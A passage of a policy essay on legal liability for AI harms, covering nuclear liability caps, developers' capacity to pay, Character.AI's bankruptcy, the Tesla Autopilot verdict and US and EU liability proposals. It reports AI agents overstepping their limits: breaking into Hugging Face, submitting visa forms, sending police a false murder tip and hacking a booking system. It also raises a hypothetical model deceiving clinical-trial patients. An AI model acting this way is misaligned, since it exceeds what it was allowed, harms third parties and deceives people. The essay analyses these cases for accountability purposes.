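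### Safety under a cap

If a company with one reactor caused a $100 billion accident, it would pay at most $166 million beyond its insurance coverage, or less than 0.2% of the harm, and the owner of every other reactor would pay the same. The company would also lose a plant worth billions of dollars, so its incentive to prevent an accident is stronger than the payment alone implies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for cleaning up each site, which suggests how large the damage to the site itself can be.

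The owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, regardless of how much it owes outsiders. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that the owner pays nothing for harm above the cap, so it has less reason to limit the radiation that escapes once a meltdown has begun.

No one knows whether American plants are less safe as a result. Heyes argues that a profit-seeking company will take fewer precautions if it has little liability and some freedom to choose them, but he accepts that there is hardly any evidence. He quotes the economist Ralph Winter, who testified in a lawsuit over Canada's similar cap. Winter was sure that the cap made accidents more likely, but could not say whether by 13% or 35%.

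The Department of Energy (2023) takes the opposite view about its own contractors, saying that the government's promise to pay supports safe practices. The department is not neutral, since it relies on those contractors. In the 1980s environmental groups wanted it to recover the government's payments from any contractor whose negligence had caused an accident. The contractors objected, and department officials worried that even a rule limited to gross negligence might drive some of them away. Congress chose fines and criminal penalties for safety violations instead.

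The best argument that the Act has helped safety is that its shared second layer gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another. The owner of each of the 95 reactors could owe up to $166 million for somebody else's carelessness. Trout, who wants a similar scheme for AI, points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect its own plants. A mutual insurer that covers the plants requires its members to belong to the institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

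But the owners had other reasons to police themselves. Another accident could have turned the public against every plant or brought stricter regulation, and Trout counts both pressures among the causes of the institute's success. The same inspections might have happened with a higher cap or no cap.

The commission advised Congress in 2021 to renew the Act for only ten years, mainly because companies were beginning to build new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress renewed it for 40 years in 2024.

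## AI companies: what they could be made to pay

AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so victims of a disaster caused by an AI system would have to sue under ordinary law. How much they collected would depend mainly on whether they could trace the harm to the developer and on how much the developer owned.

### Agents that acted unnoticed

In 2026 two leading developers found out late what their own AI agents had done to other organisations. One of them, OpenAI, took nearly a week to realise that its systems had broken into Hugging Face. More than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

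Anthropic took longer to disclose what one of its agents had done. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that the agent tried to fill in visa applications on US State Department forms and sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments involved only months afterwards, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its logs. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay over the tip "unacceptable".

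A delay of weeks or months doesn't by itself let a company escape liability, since victims usually have years to sue. It matters more who connects the harm to the company. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in. But in the Anthropic cases, the visa forms were incomplete and never processed, and the police treated the tip as spam, so the link to an AI company might never have come out if Anthropic had not searched its logs and reported what it found. The chance of being held liable for harm of this kind therefore depends heavily on the developer's honesty.

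Suppose victims notice half of the harms that AI agents cause them, trace half of those to a developer, and win half of the resulting cases. The developer then pays for one harm in eight, so damages must be multiplied by eight to make it bear the full cost. If a disclosure rule raised the share traced from 50% to 90%, the developer would pay for 22.5% of the harms and the multiplier would fall to about 4.4. Disclosure is the better remedy where it works, because larger awards give the developer more reason not to look through its logs.

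The White House responded to Anthropic's report by ordering the leading AI companies to disclose any "rogue AI" incidents they knew of and to help the organisations affected. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of them. Because the order covered only incidents the companies already knew of, it did not make them search for others.

Many of these harms are also too small to justify a lawsuit. Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place may never learn why, and could claim only a few dollars. Even if a court added nine times as much in punitive damages, the total would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. The bedbug case raised the same problem, but the guests knew which motel was responsible,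 and each had a $5,000 injury.

Harm from chatbots is easier to trace, because the victim's family can often read the conversation. The parties in those cases usually dispute whether the chatbot caused the victim's death.

### What the largest developers could pay

Lawfare uses Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, as a benchmark for an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure. It argues that probably no AI company could cover a loss that large alone. The table compares several sums with that loss and with the trillion-dollar catastrophe used in earlier examples.

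| Resource | Amount | Share of $125 billion | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for AI risks that OpenAI had reportedly bought by late 2025 | Up to $300 million | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors and publishers | $1.5 billion | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| Money Anthropic raised in February 2026 | $30 billion | 24% | 3% |
| Anthropic's value in that funding round, after a 90% fall | $38 billion | 30% | 4% |
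| Shareholders' equity of Alphabet, Google's parent, at the end of 2024 | $325 billion | All of it | 33% |

The fourth row accounts for the fall in share price that a disaster could cause. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, but they were paying for future profits, which a catastrophe might wipe out. Tepco's shares lost about 90% of their value after Fukushima. Since that valuation, Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and a listing could raise much more money. Alphabet is an exception to Lawfare's claim on paper, but much of its equity is in data centres and other assets that it could not sell quickly.

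A developer may also escape liability. If it could pay at most $38 billion and had a one-in-four chance of being held liable for a $125 billion disaster, it would expect to pay $9.5 billion, or under 8% of the harm. Punitive damages could not raise that figure, because the developer would already be paying all it could if held liable.

Insurance so far adds little to what AI companies could pay. When the Financial Times reported the size of OpenAI's cover in October 2025, one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, and some large insurers have sought broader exclusions of their own. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, attributes the industry's unease to the difficulty of establishing foreseeability and causation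 when nobody can fully explain why a model failed. Exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as developers. A hospital whose policy excludes AI may have only its own assets to compensate a patient injured by its AI agent.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, shows how little an injured person may be able to collect from an AI company. Several families sued it after their children killed themselves or suffered psychological harm. Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of these cases, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

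Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The accounts suggest that running costs were the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's report on the court papers, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $9.5 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without any lawsuits.

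Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The winning bid for its app and brand was just over $32 million, and Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to its technology, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Together, the two bids come to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before it filed for bankruptcy, and at that rate it would lose another $20 million or more before the sale closes at the end of December.

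The buyers do not expect to take on the lawsuits. The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offers the assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. Anyone with an unpaid claim would then have to seek a share of the sale money, along with the other creditors. An early draft of the sale rules would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, but the company dropped that paragraph, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). Dropping it protects families who missed the deadline, but does not give them more money to share. The judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Attorneys general from 42 states have objected to it, mainly over the privacy of users' conversations.

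In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders, and Character.AI used most of that money to buy out its investors. Two months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Nothing suggests that the deal was meant to avoid claims, but it left less money for later victims, just as it would have if the owners had planned it that way. The families' best protection was probably that they had also sued Google.

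When an American company is liquidated, punitive damages are paid only after ordinary unsecured creditors have been paid in full. This protects those creditors, since one victim's punitive award would otherwise come out of another victim's compensation. But it means a company near bankruptcy has almost no reason to fear punitive damages.

### How current law reaches AI

Most claims over AI harm depend on negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and Weil argued in Noema that only well-established precautions count. This makes negligence hard to prove, because AI development has few such precautions. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. But he thinks negligence can still push companies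 towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey are more optimistic about the existing law in a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND. They find that developers already face a serious risk of liability if they fall behind the industry's best safety practices, although courts in different states may disagree about whether a developer should pay when somebody else misuses its model. Safety research can therefore change what the law requires. Once researchers publish a cheap way to prevent a model from helping with a cyberattack, a developer that ignores it is much easier to sue.

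A claim can succeed even when it is hard to see inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer that something was wrong with the car without examining its software. The inference is harder when an AI agent has taken hundreds of steps, using several companies' tools, before somebody gets hurt. The model's developer, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task can blame one another.

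Product liability avoids some of these problems, but only if an AI system is a product. In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court or a jury could consider either point. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of one of its model bills, still describes courts as unsure whether AI models are products.

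OpenAI now faces more of these cases than Character.AI did. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other alleged harms from ChatGPT. Eight state attorneys general filed another in October, accusing OpenAI of presenting the chatbot as safe when it was not. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

### Punitive damages sought and won

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, asked for punitive damages when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later amended their complaint to accuse the company of deliberately weakening its safeguards. The change matters because punitive damages usually require more than proof that the safeguards were inadequate.

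VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describe the test as whether a company "knew the danger and shipped anyway". They expect plaintiffs' lawyers to read juries the public warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic. They also expect company lawyers to press executives to be less candid as a result. The companies will reply that they talked about the dangers because they were working to reduce them.

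A chief executive's general warning that AI could cause a catastrophe should count for little as evidence of recklessness, because the executive has not admitted knowing that a particular model would deceive patients in a clinical trial. An internal test in which that model deceived patients would be much stronger evidence, though using it in court would give developers another reason not to run such tests. A court could limit this effect by asking what the company did after it saw the result.

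The largest AI-related award so far is the $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Florida reached for his dropped phone, and his car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury put total compensation at $129 million and Tesla's share of the blame at a third, so Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation plus all the punitive damages.

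Tesla's bill of $243 million is nearly 1.9 times the full $129 million of harm. By the economists' formula, that would be the right amount if Tesla paid for about 53% of such crashes. The jury almost certainly didn't calculate this, but the case shows how a company might escape paying. The plaintiffs hired an expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find, and a family with a smaller claim might not have been able to afford the expert.

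Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The company also argued that the two sides had agreed before trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own $43 million share, its total bill falls to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the full $129 million, in which case the limit has no effect. The difference matters for a developer that shares the blame with its customers, because a limit based on its own share of compensation would be lower the less blame it bore, even if its conduct was reckless.

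### American bills

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the strictest of the current proposals in July 2026 for state legislatures to adapt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which the bill defines as any of the following:

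- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths, injuries and property damage count towards these totals if they happen within 12 months, and the bill adds up the deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models. A company whose chatbots caused 100 separate deaths in a year could therefore be strictly liable for them, whereas the families of 99 victims would have to rely on existing law. A threshold like this makes the hundredth death very expensive for the developer, but gives it no extra reason to prevent the first unless it thinks it might reach the threshold.

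The bill doesn't mention punitive damages. It leaves other claims and remedies under state law intact, so victims could presumably still seek punitive damages by proving malice or recklessness, subject to any state cap. It also allows the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties of up to $5 million for each violation, with no limit if the harm involves critical infrastructure. The uncapped penalty is the closest thing in the bill to a charge for catastrophic risk, but the bill gives courts no formula for setting it.

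The bill does not cover near misses. In Weil's clinical-trial example, 100 patients become very ill, which is too few to count as a catastrophe, so they would still need to prove negligence or a defect. When the harm is large enough to count, the developer may be unable to pay for it, and the bill does not require insurance. However, each frontier developer that contributed to a harmful model would be liable for the whole loss, so victims could collect from a rich one if another was bankrupt. A parent company that ran the developer's AI work day to day would also be liable, which would make it harder to avoid liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

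Illinois's SB 3444 would instead use similar thresholds to protect developers from lawsuits. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the protection would cover "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports.

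| Conduct of the developer before a disaster that kills 100 people | Future of Life Institute's bill | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Took reasonable care | Pays compensation | Protected if it published its reports |
| Careless but not reckless | Pays compensation | Protected if it published its reports |
| Reckless | Pays compensation, and punitive damages if state law allows them | Loses its protection, so it could owe both |

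The Illinois bill would leave punitive damages available in roughly the same cases as now, because a reckless developer would lose the bill's protection and recklessness also satisfies the usual test for punitive damages. But the bill would remove ordinary compensation for carelessness, so liability would give a developer no reason to take precautions when skipping them would be careless but not reckless. The public reports might help by exposing dangerous practices, but they would not make the developer pay for the risk.

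Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill for the states would do something similar, but it covers only frontier models and counts the developer as the manufacturer. The companion bill adds to existing product liability law, and its summary includes no change to punitive damages.

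Federal law could also limit states' power. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough". If the final version covered liability, nobody could use the Future of Life Institute's bill even if a state passed it.

### European rules

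In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to govern negligence claims over AI. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

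A separate Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence. These rules should make developers more likely to pay when their systems injure people.

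The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. It removes countries' power to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products. However, it covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost personal data. If an AI agent shut down a port for a month, businesses that lost trade could not recover their losses under the directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

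### The case against strict liability

Kahn's article summarises three objections to strict liability for AI developers: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might encourage developers to compete with their own customers.

A developer that owns $38 billion can't pay for $125 billion of harm under any rule. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that the institute's bill would make developers fix their models before release. The bill is likely to do this for disasters somewhat above its thresholds, such as $2 billion of property damage, which a large developer could pay for. It is much less likely to do so for the worst disasters.

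Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Under the institute's bill, a frontier developer that released one would be strictly liable for five years for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of it. The developer would have no way to monitor how people used the model, withdraw it after an accident, or charge each user a fee to cover the risk. If a small company removed the safeguards and a terrorist then used the modified model, the bill would exempt the small company, although it might still be liable under other laws. Some developers would probably stop releasing the weights of their most capable models.

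Whether that would be a loss depends on the model. Researchers and small businesses get large benefits from open models without paying the developer, so full liability could stop a developer from releasing a useful one. But developers cannot withdraw an open model after release, which is a good reason to make them think hard beforehand. The five-year limit is arbitrary either way, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after five years.

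The objection about customers follows from how developers are paid. A developer that supplies a model to a hospital may receive a small fee for each use, but under strict liability it would have to pay for a catastrophe in the hospital's service. It might prefer to run the service itself, to control the risk and keep all the revenue. The institute's bill strengthens this motive by voiding any contract in which a customer promises to cover the developer's liability. Such contracts can be useful when the customer is better placed to prevent the harm. A hospital, for example, decides whether a doctor checks the system's prescriptions. The institute answers that developers use these contracts to push risk onto small firms that cannot test or repair the model.

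The bill could meet both concerns by voiding these promises only when the customer is too small to pay or had no control over the danger. It also leaves developers free to raise their fees, or to charge less to customers that monitor their agents carefully.
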